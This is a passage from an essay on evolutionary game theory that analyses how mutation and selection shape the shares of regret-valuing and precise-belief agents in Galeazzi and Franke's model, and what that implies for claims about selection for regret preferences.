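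Let a be the share of the type at each end of the chain, b the share of the type in the middle and ε the mutation rate. All three types lose the same fraction of their offspring to mutation, so their shares can stay constant only if they also gain mutants in proportion to their size. Each end gains εb from the middle, and the middle gains 2εa from the two ends. Leaving aside the few mutants that come from the unfit type, this requires

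b / a = 2a / b,

so b is √2 times a, and the three shares are in the proportions 1 to 1.41 to 1.

Mutation and selection together determine the share of the unfit type. At a mutation rate of 0.001, the two ends of the chain together produce new unfit mutants equal to about 0.058% of the population each generation (2 × 0.001 × 0.29). Unfit agents are about 2.7% less fit than the others, and some of their offspring mutate back, so the type loses about 2.8% of its members each generation. Gains and losses balance when its share is about 0.02. The offspring that mutate back join the two ends of the chain, which brings the proportions along it to 1 to 1.38 to 1, as in the simulation.

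*Neutral evolution of mutational robustness* (Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Martijn Huynen, 1999) describes this effect in molecular evolution. A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations. A large population gathers at the genotypes with the most neighbours in the network, because fewer of their mutant offspring are unfit. In Galeazzi and Franke's model, either kind of mutation in a regret-valuing agent with a precise belief produces another fit type, but at each end of the chain, one of the two possible mutations produces the unfit type.

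When mutation is rare compared with selection against unfit types, the proportions depend on the shape of the network, and the mutation rate affects only how long they take to appear. At a rate of one in a thousand, a departure from the final proportions halves about every 490 generations, and at one in a million, about every 490,000. These proportions also require a population large enough to produce many mutants in every generation. A small population with rare mutations usually contains only one type at a time and moves among the three types, spending about a third of its time at each.

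### Is this selection for regret preferences?

In the simulation, 69% of agents value low regret and 31% value fitness. The share with precise beliefs is also 69%. Regret preferences and precise beliefs are equally common because the only type that does badly combines a preference for fitness with an imprecise belief, so changing either trait removes the disadvantage. The model therefore supports the claim that evolution favours precise beliefs as strongly as the claim that it favours regret preferences.

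A preference for low regret improves an agent's choices, and is selected for, when the agent's belief is imprecise. If the belief is precise, the preference does not affect what the agent does or how many offspring it has. It then helps only those offspring that inherit the preference but lose the precise belief. One could call this selection for robustness against mutation, if fitness included descendants over many generations. But the benefit is tiny, since a fitness-valuing agent with a precise belief loses 2.7% of the fitness of one offspring in a thousand, or 0.0027% on average.

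Such a weak effect can decide the outcome only if the mechanisms are otherwise almost equal. Suppose the extra work of computing regret reduced an agent's fitness by 1%. With the same mutation rate, about 87% of the population would value fitness and have precise beliefs, and about 10% would value low regret.

The result also depends on how easily each trait mutates. If preferences mutated a third as often as beliefs, about 86% of the fit agents would value low regret and 58% would have precise beliefs. If beliefs mutated a third as often as preferences, these figures would be reversed. Sexual reproduction also changes the shares. If offspring were equally likely to inherit each trait from either parent, and each trait still mutated at a rate of 0.001, about 83% of agents would value low regret. Agents from the two ends of the chain would often have unfit offspring together, while an agent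 from the middle and a partner from either end would have them only through mutation.

Redescribing regret as a choice principle produces a larger change. Suppose that all agents value fitness and inherit one of three rules: expected utility maximisation at even odds, minimax regret or maximin. Each rule can mutate directly into either of the others. Two types in the original model become one, because both in effect maximise expected utility. With the same fitness and mutation rate as in the original model, the population settles at about 48% expected utility maximisers, 48% regret minimisers and 3.5% maximin agents, compared with 69%, 29% and 2% in that model.

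The agents in the two versions have the same possible behaviours, with the same fitness, and differ only in how mutation leads from one behaviour to another. A theorist who picks one description for convenience is therefore also making an assumption about inheritance. Behavioural ecologists often make what Fawcett and colleagues call the phenotypic gambit, the assumption that genetic architecture doesn't limit which traits can evolve. That may be reasonable when one behaviour is clearly fitter than another, but here the types that behave alike differ only in their genetic architecture.

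To show that the preference version is correct for some species, biologists would need to find that an animal's concern with regret can vary separately from the precision of its beliefs. If breeding or mutation could make the beliefs less precise without changing the concern with regret, that concern would be a separate inherited part of the mechanism, as Galeazzi and Franke's model requires. But it might still not be a preference, since an animal could also inherit a rule for comparing shortfalls separately from its beliefs. Biologists would also have to show that the concern remained when the rest of the choice principle changed.
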